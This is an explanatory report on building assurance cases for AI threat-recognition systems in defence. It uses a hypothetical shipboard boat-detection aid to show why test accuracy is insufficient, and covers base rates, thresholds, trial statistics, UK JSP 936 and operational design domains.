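# Assurance cases for AI threat recognition in defence: what must be shown besides model accuracy

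## Threat recognition systems and assurance cases

An AI threat recognition system combines sensors, an AI model, a display and operating procedures to mark objects or activity as possible threats, so that people or weapons can respond. The objects might be vehicles in drone video, aircraft on radar or small boats near a warship. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety, and the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries have used safety cases for years.

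Developers usually report a recognition model's quality as a score on a set of test images. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), a study of how the US military buys AI, notes that the behaviour of AI systems can vary with their inputs and operating conditions, and that nobody can test every combination. Assurance therefore has to cover changing conditions and monitoring in use as well as static test accuracy.

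### From camera to decision

In a hypothetical example, a warship is anchored off a fishing port. A camera on its mast covers the water, and a computer labels each approaching small boat as a threat or non-threat for the watch officer, who decides what to do.

Suppose a ship's camera captures a boat three kilometres away. In the image, the boat is perhaps forty pixels wide and blurred by haze and the ship's roll. Later stages cannot recover detail that the camera failed to capture. The AI model uses the image to compute a score from 0 to 1, say 0.83, which reflects how closely the boat resembles those that people labelled "threat" in the training images. The software then compares the score with a threshold that somebody chose before the ship sailed. At a score of 0.83, the software alerts the officer with a red outline on the screen and a tone if the threshold is 0.70, but not if it is 0.90.

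To interpret the alert, the officer checks the radar track, looks through binoculars, tries the radio and thinks about what boats usually do here at this hour. She may then do nothing, hail the boat, move the ship or send the crew to their weapons.

A test score covers the middle of this chain, from image to mark. Even when the mark is right, the ship can come to harm because the alert arrived too late or the officer was busy at another screen. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), illustrates the timing problem with a vehicle that decides to change direction three seconds after it has hit a tree.

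The word "threat" also covers several distinct judgements. Detecting an object means establishing that something is there, such as a boat rather than a wave. Recognising it means assigning it to a class, such as small open motorboat. Identifying it means determining the particular type or vessel, such as the blue skiff that leaves the port every morning. Judging it hostile means concluding that the people aboard intend to attack. Usage varies somewhat over where recognition ends and identification begins, but the gap between identifying a boat and judging it hostile is much larger. A good enough image may show what a boat is, but it can't show what the crew intends. Two identical skiffs, one carrying nets and the other carrying explosives under nets, can produce the same pixels. Speed, course and radio silence help, but a fisherman in a hurry with a broken radio looks much the same as an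 attacker.

A model that outputs "threat" does something narrower than the word suggests. Dstl describes training data as a partial expression of a system's requirements, and on that view the people who labelled the images decided, perhaps without much discussion, what "threat" would mean aboard this ship. An assurance case has to state which parts of identifying a threat the model performs and who performs the rest. Here the model detects boats and sorts them by appearance, and the officer judges whether they are hostile.

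### Three roles for the same model

A navy could use this trained model, unchanged, to direct the officer's attention, recommend an action to her, or trigger a weapon. Two kinds of mistake matter in each use. A miss is a real threat that the system does not mark, and a false alarm is a harmless object that it marks as a threat.

| Role | What the mark does | After a false alarm | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
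| Directing attention | Outlines a boat on the screen | The officer wastes a look | A lookout may still spot the boat |
| Recommending action | Proposes, say, warning shots | The officer may fire near a harmless crew | The officer gets no prompt and may wait too long |
| Triggering a weapon | Fires a gun | Harmless people may die | The gun stays silent, perhaps with nobody watching |

If the aid only directs attention, its sponsors need to show that an officer with the aid notices dangerous boats sooner than an officer without it, and that the alerts do not draw her attention away from boats the model has missed. This is the lightest burden of proof of the three, but it grows quickly if the navy decides that the aid can replace a lookout. Once the aid recommends warning shots, the sponsors also have to show that warning shots are a sensible response to what the model has actually recognised,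 and that the officer has the time and information to refuse. People tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, so her formal right to refuse does little to show that she would reject a bad recommendation.

If a score above the threshold fires the gun automatically, the assurance case needs a different kind of argument, because an officer no longer judges in the moment whether a boat is hostile. That judgement now rests on the threshold and any firing conditions people set beforehand. Even strong evidence that the model classifies boats well by appearance does not show whether a boat of that appearance intends to attack.

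Some systems fall between decision support and full autonomy. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025) separates tools that support human decisions from more autonomous systems with humans "in-the-loop, on-the-loop, or out-of-the-loop". In common usage, a human in the loop approves each action, a human on the loop supervises and can step in, and a human out of the loop does neither. If a gun fires unless an officer cancels within five seconds, the officer is on the loop, and the navy must also show that five seconds is long enough for her to judge whether to cancel.

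The amount of evidence needed also varies, as well as its content. Dstl ties the level of assurance to risk, which combines the likelihood and consequences of failure, and to exposure, which is the number of copies of a system in use and how long they are used. One ship trying the aid for a month needs less evidence than a fleet using it for ten years, even if every ship uses it only to direct attention.

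### The UK directive on dependable AI

UK defence policy includes this link between reliance and proof. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies to all defence projects that include AI. It is a Joint Service Publication, part of the series in which the ministry issues rules for its staff and the armed forces. Part 1 is a directive that uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The ministry has since called it the "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

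The directive's list of examples in scope starts with object detection, recognition and identification software for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and also includes decision support tools. Predictive text on a commercial phone would be out of scope. The ship's aid would probably qualify either as recognition software or as a decision support tool.

The directive builds on five ethical principles from a policy paper of 2022:

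- Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life.
- Responsibility: humans must answer for what the system brings about, and must have defined means of controlling it.
- Understanding: the people who work with the system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their part in its use.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must work actively against unexpected or unintended biases and harms.
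- Reliability: the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

A test score is mostly evidence about reliability, and about only part of it. The Ministry of Defence defines reliable operation as meeting the intended outcomes within acceptable performance limits. It treats this as distinct from robustness, which concerns inputs outside the intended design, and security, which includes protection against an adversary. For example, a high score on ordinary images of boats is evidence of reliability.

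Several of the compulsory rules depend on the role a system plays. Confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it, and risk owners, the people with authority to accept the risk that remains, must judge whether the evidence is adequate. Teams must show that the system meets its performance targets, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If a system has more than one mode or level of autonomy, they must analyse its impact on people in all of them. If the context of use changes, they must reassess how humans exert control and who is accountable. Where AI gives "advice" to an operator, teams are also advised to identify her other sources of information to understand how much the AI influences her decisions. Under ministry policy, two kinds of application merit special attention, and one is AI in kinetic effects, meaning the use of physical force. A navy that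 first approved the ship's aid for directing attention could not apply that approval to its use with the gun.

A project cannot look up whether a threat recognition aid is permitted, because the ministry declines to list compliant and non-compliant systems. It reasons that compliance depends on how a system does its work, not on what the work is. That is defensible, but it relies heavily on the quality of each project's evidence. The directive's cover note also describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools are still in development. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a discussion tool made in collaboration with Dstl, lists Part 2, which contains the guidance, as unavailable to the general public. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of Part 1 and found eight areas of practical difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument,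 according to the abstract carried in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* (2026). The ministry has promised to review the directive at least every two years. The current text, V1.1, dates from November 2024, so a review is due by November 2026, and anyone who relies on the exact wording should check for a later version.

### The parts of an assurance case

In an assurance case, a claim is a statement that the case must show to be true. Evidence is the material offered in support, such as trial reports, analyses, audits and training records. An argument is the connected series of claims that leads from the evidence to the overall claim. The context is the set of conditions in which the claim is supposed to hold. Some evidence comes from the product itself, such as a trial of the finished aid at sea, and some from the way people built it, such as a record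 of who labelled the training images and how often the labellers disagreed.

Kapusta and colleagues give a practical reason for collecting all this in one argument. Separate reviews can each find no problem and still miss the same weakness. Security testers may look for familiar software weaknesses without checking how a subtly altered image affects the model. A safety board may approve a robot's mechanical parts without knowing that such an image could make the robot move dangerously.

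Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The usual form is Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out its rules; the group belongs to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a UK professional network. A claim appears as a "goal" in a rectangle and a reference to evidence as a "solution" in a circle. Context has a shape with rounded ends. Here is a small piece of argument for the ship, with invented figures:

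```
+------------------------------+      .----------------------------.
| G1  GOAL                     |     ( C1  CONTEXT                  )
| The aid marks at least 95%   |     ( Daylight; visibility over    )
| of attacking boats before    |----▷( 5 km; boats 5 to 15 m long   )
| they come within 1,000 m     |      '----------------------------'
+------------------------------+
               |
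               ▼
      .------------------.
     ( Sn1  SOLUTION      )
     ( Report of sea      )
     ( trial, 200 runs    )
      '------------------'
```

The solid arrowhead means "supported by" and the hollow one means "in the context of". The diagram therefore represents an argument that the sea trial is enough to establish the 95 per cent claim for daylight, good visibility and boats of that size. Larger arguments split a goal into sub-goals and can include a strategy, which explains the split, as well as assumptions and justifications. The notation forbids loops, so a goal may not support itself, even indirectly. For example, a team could not argue that officers are right to trust the alerts because officers usually agree with them, and then that the alerts are sound because officers trust them.

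Drawing the argument as boxes and arrows proves nothing, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses, but it makes the argument easier to challenge. Suppose navy crews played the attackers in grey inflatables, while real attackers would come in local fishing boats. The trial report may be accurate and still not support the claim, in which case the fault lies in the downward arrow from claim to evidence. The group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) calls for a justification of any difference between the basis of the evidence and the context of the claim, and that justification is missing here.

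The guidance also forbids authors to leave out unwelcome results. If the aid marked 194 of the 200 boats, but all six it missed were among the ten that approached out of a low sun, the overall figure of 97 per cent would still meet the target, but the authors would have to narrow the context, weaken the claim or show why it still holds. Dstl goes further and treats a complete absence of negative evidence as a sign that nobody has looked hard enough for it.

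### The claim at the top

The 95 per cent goal is too narrow to be the assurance case's top claim, because it leaves out false alarms, the officer and everything that happens after the trial. Kapusta and colleagues propose a general top claim, that "the system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks", while it operates within its defined scope and throughout its lifecycle. They work at the US Department of Defense, the MITRE Corporation and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, but their framework is a proposal, not adopted US policy.

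Each phrase adds to what must be shown about the ship's aid. The intended outcome is that the officer learns of a dangerous boat in time to act, which test images alone cannot show. The defined scope, known as the operational design domain, covers the waters, weather and types of boat for which the navy approves the aid. The framework defines harm to include damage to people, property, the environment, society and the mission, so it covers both the shooting of a fisherman and a ship staying in port because its crew no longer believes the alarms. The lifecycle runs from design to disposal and includes every retraining of the model. For Kapusta and colleagues, a system's assurance after fielding depends on whether it remains effective and its risks remain acceptable.

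The word "unacceptable" is a weak spot in the wording. The framework does not set a required level of performance or a limit on risk for any particular system. Under it, developers should establish criteria by which the people concerned can express their confidence, and a system counts as assured once those people have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case for it. But people can be confident and wrong, and they can accept a case in which nobody has stated how many misses or false alarms would be too many. For the ship's aid, the claim is not definite enough to be true or false until those numbers are written down.

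## What an accuracy score shows and leaves out

Suppose the navy does write the numbers down. Over a season of 100 days, 10,000 small boats approach the anchored ship, and ten of them carry attackers. The aid marks 95 per cent of the threats and leaves 98 per cent of the harmless boats unmarked. Averaged over many such seasons, the counts look like this:

| | Real threats | Harmless boats | Total |
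|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 9.5 | 199.8 | 209.3 |
| Not marked | 0.5 | 9,790.2 | 9,790.7 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all boats that the aid gets right. Precision is the share of its alerts that concern real threats.

```
accuracy  = (9.5 + 9,790.2) / 10,000  =  98.0%
precision =  9.5 / (9.5 + 199.8)      =   4.5%
```

So a developer can truthfully report 98 per cent accuracy for an aid whose alerts are wrong more than 95 times in 100. A broken screen that never shows an alert would score higher, at 99.9 per cent, because it would get all 9,990 harmless boats right while missing all ten attackers. Harmless boats make up nearly the whole total, so accuracy mostly measures how well the aid classifies them.

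The same problem arises in security screening, with almost the same numbers. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US review of lie detector research, imagines a workforce of 10,000 people that includes ten spies. It assumes a test better than any real polygraph and compares two settings. On the sensitive setting, eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail the test, and its accuracy is 84 per cent. On the lenient setting, accuracy rises above 99.5 per cent because only 39 loyal employees fail, but the test catches only two spies.

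Precision can also mislead, because a low figure can go with a manageable number of false alarms. Precision of 4.5 per cent here means about two false alarms a day, which a watch officer might well manage if they don't lead her to stop looking at alerts. The useful numbers are the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the amount of traffic.

### How rare threats change the meaning of an alert

The base rate is the share of all observed objects that really are threats, here 10 in 10,000. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of threats that the aid marks, and *f* for the share of harmless boats that it marks. Then:

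```
accuracy  = b × d + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

                    b × d
precision = -------------------------
             b × d + (1 − b) × f
```

The next table is for the same aid, with *d* at 95 per cent and *f* at 2 per cent, and only the number of attackers changes.

| Threats among 10,000 boats | True alerts | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 96.5% | 97.9% |
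| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 98.0% | 32.4% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 98.0% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 200 | 98.0% | 0.5% |

Accuracy barely moves, while precision falls from nearly certain to nearly nothing. An alert from this aid always multiplies the odds that a boat is a threat by the same factor, *d* / *f*, or 47.5. If the odds start at 1 to 999, an alert raises them to about 1 to 21. That is a large change, and the boat is still probably harmless. (Silence is informative as well. An unmarked boat has about 1 chance in 20,000 of being a threat, down from 1 in 1,000.)

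Even if the aid marked every attacker, precision would rise only from 4.5 to 4.8 per cent. For half of all alerts to be real, the aid would have to mark fewer than one harmless boat in 1,000, and it now marks one in 50. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per correct detection far more than accuracy or the threshold does. In its model, that number is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is a serious risk than when one in two is.

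Test sets tend to hide all this. A model would learn very little from ten attackers in 10,000 images, and the Ministry of Defence notes in JSP 936 that rare classes might need to be over-represented in the data for the model to classify them properly in use. The Ministry also asks for verification data that include unusual cases at the edge of the approved conditions. Both are sensible ways to build and stress-test a model. But if half the test images show threats, the aid's precision on the test is 98 per cent, which does not show how precise it will be at the port. The sponsors have to recalculate precision for the traffic they expect.

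They won't know that traffic exactly. The National Research Council accepts that nobody ever knows the true base rate in a screening problem, but says rough bounds are possible, citing one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. An honest report for the ship would therefore give precision as a range. If intelligence officers think that between 1 and 100 boats in 10,000 are hostile, precision is between 0.5 and 32 per cent.

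### Choosing the threshold

Someone still has to decide how suspicious a boat must look before the aid sounds its tone. Lowering that threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) examines how to make such choices when some mistakes are worse than others.

Let *q* be the probability that a particular boat is a threat, given everything the aid has observed. Let C_false be the loss from a false alarm and C_miss the loss from a miss. For now, we assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

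```
expected cost of alerting       =  (1 − q) × C_false
expected cost of staying silent =  q × C_miss

alert when   q × C_miss  >  (1 − q) × C_false
that is,     q  >  C_false / (C_false + C_miss)
```

If the navy judges a miss to be 99 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent, so the aid should alert the officer even to a boat that is 98 per cent likely to be harmless. With the same weights, the less accurate system is better, because a season with the aid results in about 249 units of harm (half a miss at 99 units, plus 200 false alarms at one unit each), compared with 990 for a season with the broken screen.

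The rule assumes that an alert prevents the loss. If a slow crew means the officer can stop only half of the attacks the aid flags, an alert is worth half as much, and the software's threshold should rise to about 2 per cent.

It also needs a real probability, and a model's score usually isn't one. The boat described earlier scored 0.83. Suppose the developers trained and checked the model on images of which half showed threats, and 83 per cent of the boats with that score were threats. The odds that such a boat was a threat were then about 4.9 to 1. Before any scoring, the odds of a threat are 999 times lower at the port than in the images, so the same score there means a chance of about 0.5 per cent. That is below the 1 per cent threshold, so the officer should get no alert. A boat there would need a score of about 0.91 to reach 1 per cent. This conversion holds only if the attackers and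 fishermen at the port look like those in the images, so that only their proportions differ.

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the base rate and the severity of errors combine into a single ratio: the frequency of threats times the severity of a miss, divided by the frequency of harmless objects times the severity of a false alarm. If the ship moves to a port where attackers are about ten times rarer, the old score threshold remains right only if the navy also considers a miss ten times worse. The move alone is unlikely to change the navy's view of a miss, so the threshold should change with the port.

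A defender of the rule can point out that any threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody states it. Anyone who sets the threshold at a 10 per cent probability acts as though a miss were nine times worse than a false alarm. Many people will still object that lives can't be weighed this way. The miss may kill sailors, the false alarm may, through further mistakes, kill a fisherman, and there is no common unit for comparing these deaths. The harm also falls on different people, and the fishermen had no say in the ratio.

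The navy also does not need an exact ratio for every purpose. With the numbers above, the aid beats the broken screen whenever a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm, so people who put the ratio at 50 and people who put it at 5,000 can agree that the aid is better. The objection does hold against anyone who presents the ratio as a technical finding. The National Research Council treats weighing the two errors as a value judgement, best made by elected officials or the people they designate. By the same reasoning, a software supplier should not make that judgement alone by shipping a default setting.

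The objection is strongest when the output is an attack, because a false alarm then kills people instead of just making the officer look through binoculars. If the navy judged killing a harmless crew to be as bad as letting an attacker through, the formula would require a 50 per cent probability that the boat was hostile before firing. If the navy judged killing the crew to be nine times worse, the threshold would be 90 per cent. Firing on every alert from the ship's aid would mean shooting at about 200 harmless boats to stop nine or ten attackers. The law of armed conflict also requires the navy to distinguish combatants from civilians, and a favourable ratio of harms doesn't satisfy that duty.

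An alert requires less certainty because more evidence comes after it. The National Research Council took a similar view of the polygraph, concluding that if agencies use it for screening at all, a failed test should trigger a detailed investigation but never justify action against the employee by itself. On the ship, the officer calls the boat by radio. Suppose 90 per cent of harmless boats answer and only 20 per cent of attackers do. Silence is then eight times as likely from an attacker, and it raises the probability that a boat which triggered an alert is an attacker from 4.5 to about 28 per cent. This assumes that harmless boats which fool the camera are no more likely than others to have broken radios. Even then, nearly three in four of the boats that trigger an alert and ignore the radio are harmless.

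### What a trial can prove

These calculations assume that the 95 per cent detection rate is known. In practice the rate is an estimate from a trial, and the size of the trial limits what can be claimed.

Suppose crews playing attackers make 100 approaches and the aid marks 95 of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the usual measure of uncertainty, runs from about 89 to 98 per cent. The method used to calculate it captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials. The navy can't tell from this trial whether the aid misses one attacker in 50 or one in nine.

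The same uncertainty affects the sea trial described earlier. Its 194 marks in 200 runs give a rate of 97 per cent, above the 95 per cent target, but the confidence interval runs from about 94 to 99 per cent, so the true rate could be below the target. The trial supports the claim that the target is met but does not quite establish it at the interval's confidence level.

A trial with no misses has limits as well. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of 300 runs in a row without a miss is (1 − *m*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The largest miss rate that would still produce such a run of luck 5 per cent of the time comes from:

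```
(1 − m)^300 = 0.05
m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
```

When a system misses nothing in *n* trials, engineers often use the shortcut 3 / *n* to estimate the upper bound on its miss rate at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 runs without a miss, the bound is about 1 per cent. One miss in those 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. To lower it to one in 1,000, the navy would need about 3,000 runs without a miss.

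Ordinary service won't fill the gap quickly, because it produces evidence about false alarms much faster than about missed attackers, which are the more serious mistake. After a season, nearly 10,000 harmless boats would have passed the camera, so the navy would know the false alarm rate very well. But it would have seen only ten attackers. If the aid marked nine of them, the confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 60 to 98 per cent. Some misses would also go unrecorded, because an attacker might pass unmarked and then change his mind.

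All of these intervals depend on several assumptions. The runs must be independent, so that knowing one result doesn't help predict the next. The chance of a miss must be the same for every run, or the runs must be a random sample of the approaches the ship will face. The judges must know which boats were threats, and the developers must not have used the same runs to adjust the model. Suppose the 300 runs consisted of 30 crews who each made ten nearly identical approaches. If the aid either detects a given crew every time or misses it every time, the trial contains only 30 independent results, and a perfect record puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 10 per cent instead of 1.

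Representative sampling is the hardest condition to meet. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) define reliability by the probability that a system misclassifies the next random input. This is the total probability of all the inputs the system gets wrong, based on how likely each is to occur in use. They call this distribution of inputs the operational profile. Ordinary accuracy testing assumes that the test set matches the profile, which they say it rarely does. They add that any test set covers a tiny part of all possible images, and that a reliability claim also needs evidence about how the model responds to small changes in its inputs.

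Suppose nine-tenths of the trial attackers came in grey inflatables and the rest in local fishing boats, and that the aid marks 98 per cent of the inflatables but only 68 per cent of the fishing boats. Its score is 95 per cent. If real attackers use the boats in the opposite proportions, the same aid marks 71 per cent of them. A larger trial with the wrong mixture would give a narrower interval around the wrong number. (Changed weather and waters can do similar damage, which is one reason for limiting where the navy may use the aid.)

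Accuracy is still an inadequate measure even when the test data match the profile. Zhao and colleagues' basic quantity counts misclassifications of any kind. On the ship's traffic, it would be 2 per cent for the aid and only 0.1 per cent for the broken screen, so a team would need to calculate it separately for misses and false alarms.

### Ukraine's test of guided drones

A wartime trial in 2026 shows how little a pass mark can establish about one product. On 8 September, Ukraine's defence ministry announced the results of a test of drones with automatic guidance, according to Racurs' *Міноборони випробувало дрони з ШІ-донаведенням*. The ministry ran the test with Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation cluster, and published its own account, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

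Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

If a drone hits with probability *h* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is:

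```
P(pass) = 3 × h² × (1 − h) + h³
```

The first term covers two hits and a miss in any order, and the second covers three hits. Stopping early once the result is settled makes no difference.

| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 97% |

A drone that misses half the time would have a 50 per cent chance of passing a test with a single attempt. Even three hits in three attempts would rule out only hit rates below about 37 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

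The results show somewhat more about the seven products as a group. If every product had a true hit rate of 50 per cent, six or more would pass only about 6 per cent of the time, so the group as a whole was probably better than that. But if every product had a hit rate of 70 per cent, six or more would pass slightly more than half the time. The outcome is therefore consistent with a group of good systems, but also with a group that misses three times in ten. Outsiders can't narrow this down because the ministry published the passes but not the number of hits.

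The test may still have been reasonable for its purpose. The ministry wanted to buy effective products quickly, and described this as its first large-scale test of the technology with one scenario and clear criteria. Delay can also do harm in a war, and a buyer who can watch early deliveries in use may accept weak evidence at the start. Using the result in an assurance case for threat recognition would be a mistake. The test measured whether a drone could find, follow and hit a moving vehicle. The published scenario includes no harmless vehicles, so it yields no false alarm rate or precision. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, a human still decides whether to strike, and the test didn't examine how well that person chooses.

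### Comparison with the method being replaced

Running more trials cannot establish what level of performance is good enough. One way to set that level is to compare the new system with whatever does the job now, a principle JSP 936 calls "Globally At Least Equivalent", or GALE. Where AI supplements or replaces an existing method, whether software, human judgement or both, teams must consider whether the existing performance targets remain acceptable. If they do, the Ministry of Defence says that showing equivalent performance "may be appropriate". In its example, AI plans a vehicle's route that people used to plan, and the risk of failure should be no greater than before.

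The principle makes sense because, as the ministry observes, some systems can tolerate a number of wrong outputs as long as the overall outcome is acceptable, and the gains from AI may be lost if assurance doesn't allow for this. Human lookouts also miss boats. If a navy rejected every aid with a known miss rate, it would still rely on lookouts, whose miss rate it hasn't recorded, and might lose more ships as a result.

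The trouble starts with the word "globally", because an equal or better total can contain a new kind of failure. Imagine a trial of 1,000 approaches, 900 in inflatables and 100 in wooden fishing boats, with these misses:

| | Inflatables (900) | Wooden boats (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookouts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Aid | 9 | 60 | 69 |

The aid misses fewer boats in total, so it passes the comparison. But it misses most wooden boats, which the lookouts saw as easily as any others. Once wooden boats make up more than about 15 per cent of attackers, the lookouts do better overall, and an attacker who learns of the weakness will use a wooden boat every time. Copies of the aid also tend to make the same mistakes. If lookouts on two ships each miss one wooden boat in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both crews will miss the same boat about once in 100 approaches, whereas two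 copies of the aid may well miss it together.

As a partial safeguard, the directive requires teams to carry out a hazard analysis to identify hazards that come from using AI, and to pass any new ones up to the safety process for the whole system. A project therefore can't rely on a better average alone. For the ship's aid, the sponsors would at least have to report the results by type of boat and explain what they will do about the wooden ones. They would also need to compare false alarms, because the officer would not consider the aid equivalent to the lookouts if it missed as few attackers but interrupted her forty times as often.

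A second difficulty is that there is often no figure for human performance. Few navies could say what share of hostile boats their lookouts miss, because attacks are rare and lookouts can't log boats they don't see. The sponsors can measure it by putting lookouts through the same trial, but lookouts who know they are being tested are probably more alert than those in the fourth hour of a quiet night watch. The National Research Council met the same problem with lie detectors, since laboratory studies lacked realism and it was hard to establish in field studies who had lied. An inflated human score would set the standard for the aid too high, while a guess based on a few bad incidents would set it too low.

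Even with a fair baseline, a small trial can't show equivalence. Suppose the aid marks 95 of 100 approaches and lookouts spot 93 of another 100. The aid appears to be two points better, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about five points worse to nine points better. To claim equivalence, the sponsors should state before the trial how much worse they would tolerate, say two points, and then run enough approaches to rule out a larger shortfall. Having the lookouts and the aid watch the same boats helps, because analysts can then compare their results on each approach.

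The comparison must also match the planned use, which a test of the model against a human on still images does not. If the aid will replace a lookout, the sponsors should compare a watch with the aid to a watch with the lookout. If the aid will work beside the lookout, they should compare how the officer performs with both to how she performs with the lookout alone.

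## Defining where and when the system may be used

### What the labels mean

Comparing the aid with the lookouts requires knowing which boats were threats. The navy knows this in a sea trial, because it knows which crews are playing attackers, but not for most training images. Those images can't show intent, so the people who labelled them must have relied on something else.

One labeller may have marked boats that headed straight for the camera as threats, and another may have marked boats carrying several men and no fishing gear. Models trained on their labels would both output "threat", but for different boats. A high rate of agreement can hide this problem. If two labellers each mark 100 of the same 1,000 boats as threats and agree on 90 per cent of the boats, they disagree on 100, so only 50 boats are on both lists of threats.

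Labels can be slippery even for something physical. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, checked a fire detector's output by eye and found ambiguous pixels, so they judged the same output by three standards. The model had made 921 detections. The generous standard gave no false alarms, the moderate one 27 and the critical one 96. The limit was 52 a month, so the definition of a fire decided whether the model passed. (The study describes the critical result as a marginal miss, although 96 is nearly twice 52.)

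Researchers also merge labels for convenience. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) put tanks, cars and buses into one "vehicle" class, which for one source of training data also included hot-air balloons. This was reasonable for testing how models trained on civilian images cope with military scenes, but the resulting scores can't show whether a model can distinguish a tank from a bus.

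On the ship, the label also has to fit the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may use violence. These rules usually depend on what people do. If the officer may fire warning shots at a boat that ignores two hails inside 500 metres, a label based on the boat's appearance does not help establish whether the officer may fire. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 mentions this only briefly, noting that integrating AI may require an assessment of its effect on rules of engagement. The label also has to fit the mission. On an anti-smuggling patrol, the boats of interest might be the fast ones leaving port, which a model trained to protect an anchored ship would have learned to ignore.

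The simplest fix is to name the output after what the model recognises, such as "small open motorboat, approaching", and let the officer judge whether it is a threat. But if forty such labels appear on a busy morning, she won't know from them where to look first. If the navy wants a ranking, it should write down the visible features that raise a boat's rank and have serving sailors label a sample independently. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that training the labellers may also help where labelling takes judgement.

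### Writing the operational design domain

The Ministry of Defence requires teams to define the approved operational design domain, or ODD, clearly and limits it to conditions in which the AI has demonstrably performed acceptably. An ODD for the ship's aid might look like this, again with invented limits:

| Condition | Approved | Outside the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The mast camera at full resolution | Other cameras, compressed video, a wet lens |
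| Range | Boats between 1,000 and 3,000 m away | Boats first visible inside 1,000 m |
| Weather | Visibility over 5 km, light rain at most | Fog, heavy rain, snow |
| Light | Daylight, with the sun high or behind the camera | Night, or a low sun behind the boats |
| Sea state | Waves up to 1.25 m | Higher waves |
| Boat types | Crewed open boats 5 to 15 m long | Jet skis, uncrewed boats, swimmers |
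| Civilian traffic | Up to 20 boats in view | Crowded water where boats hide one another |
| Region | This port, with the ship at anchor | Other ports, or a ship under way |
| Adversary behaviour | Up to three boats approaching openly | Disguise or other deliberate deception |

The navy can enforce only some of these limits. It can switch the aid off at dusk, but it can't stop an attacker from arriving on a jet ski. Leaving jet skis out of the ODD makes the claim accurate but doesn't protect the ship from them, so someone has to watch for them whenever the aid is on.

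Limits also depend on each other. The boat described at the start was about forty pixels wide at three kilometres. If it was ten metres long and side-on to the camera, each metre took up four pixels. If the same boat came straight at the ship, the camera would see only its width, perhaps 2.5 metres, which would take up ten pixels at three kilometres and thirty at 1,000 metres. If the model needs forty pixels, it can recognise this boat side-on at three kilometres but bow-on only at 750 metres, which is too late to meet the goal of marking attackers before they come within 1,000 metres. A range limit that ignores size and heading would not show this difference.

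A narrow operational design domain is easier to support with evidence, but the system may then be usable too rarely to justify buying it. Suppose a ship's threat-recognition aid may be used only in daylight, good visibility and low waves, and these conditions hold 50, 80 and 70 per cent of the time respectively. If they are independent, the aid is available 28 per cent of the time. The ship still needs its lookouts for the rest, which weakens any plan to replace them.

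The supplier's ODD may be different again. When the ministry buys a civilian robotic or autonomous system, its teams must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the makers designed for and those of military use, and test for any drop in performance. The same question would arise if a model built to count harbour traffic were used on a warship. Every model for real-world use must also come with a record of its known errors, weaknesses and assumptions. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Defence AI Centre's 2026 handbook for practitioners goes further and calls for data cards and system cards, because a model card alone doesn't give enough of the system's context.

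### Conditions that fail together

A team could test every row of that table separately and still miss a dangerous combination. Suppose the aid examines five frames of video and alerts the officer if it finds the boat in at least two. If it finds the boat in a share *p* of frames, and the frames are independent, then:

```
P(alert) = 1 − (1 − p)^5 − 5 × p × (1 − p)^4
```

| Conditions | Frames with a detection | Chance of an alert |
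|---|---|---|
| Glare only | 70% | 97% |
| High waves only | 70% | 97% |
| Both, with unrelated effects | 49% | 80% |
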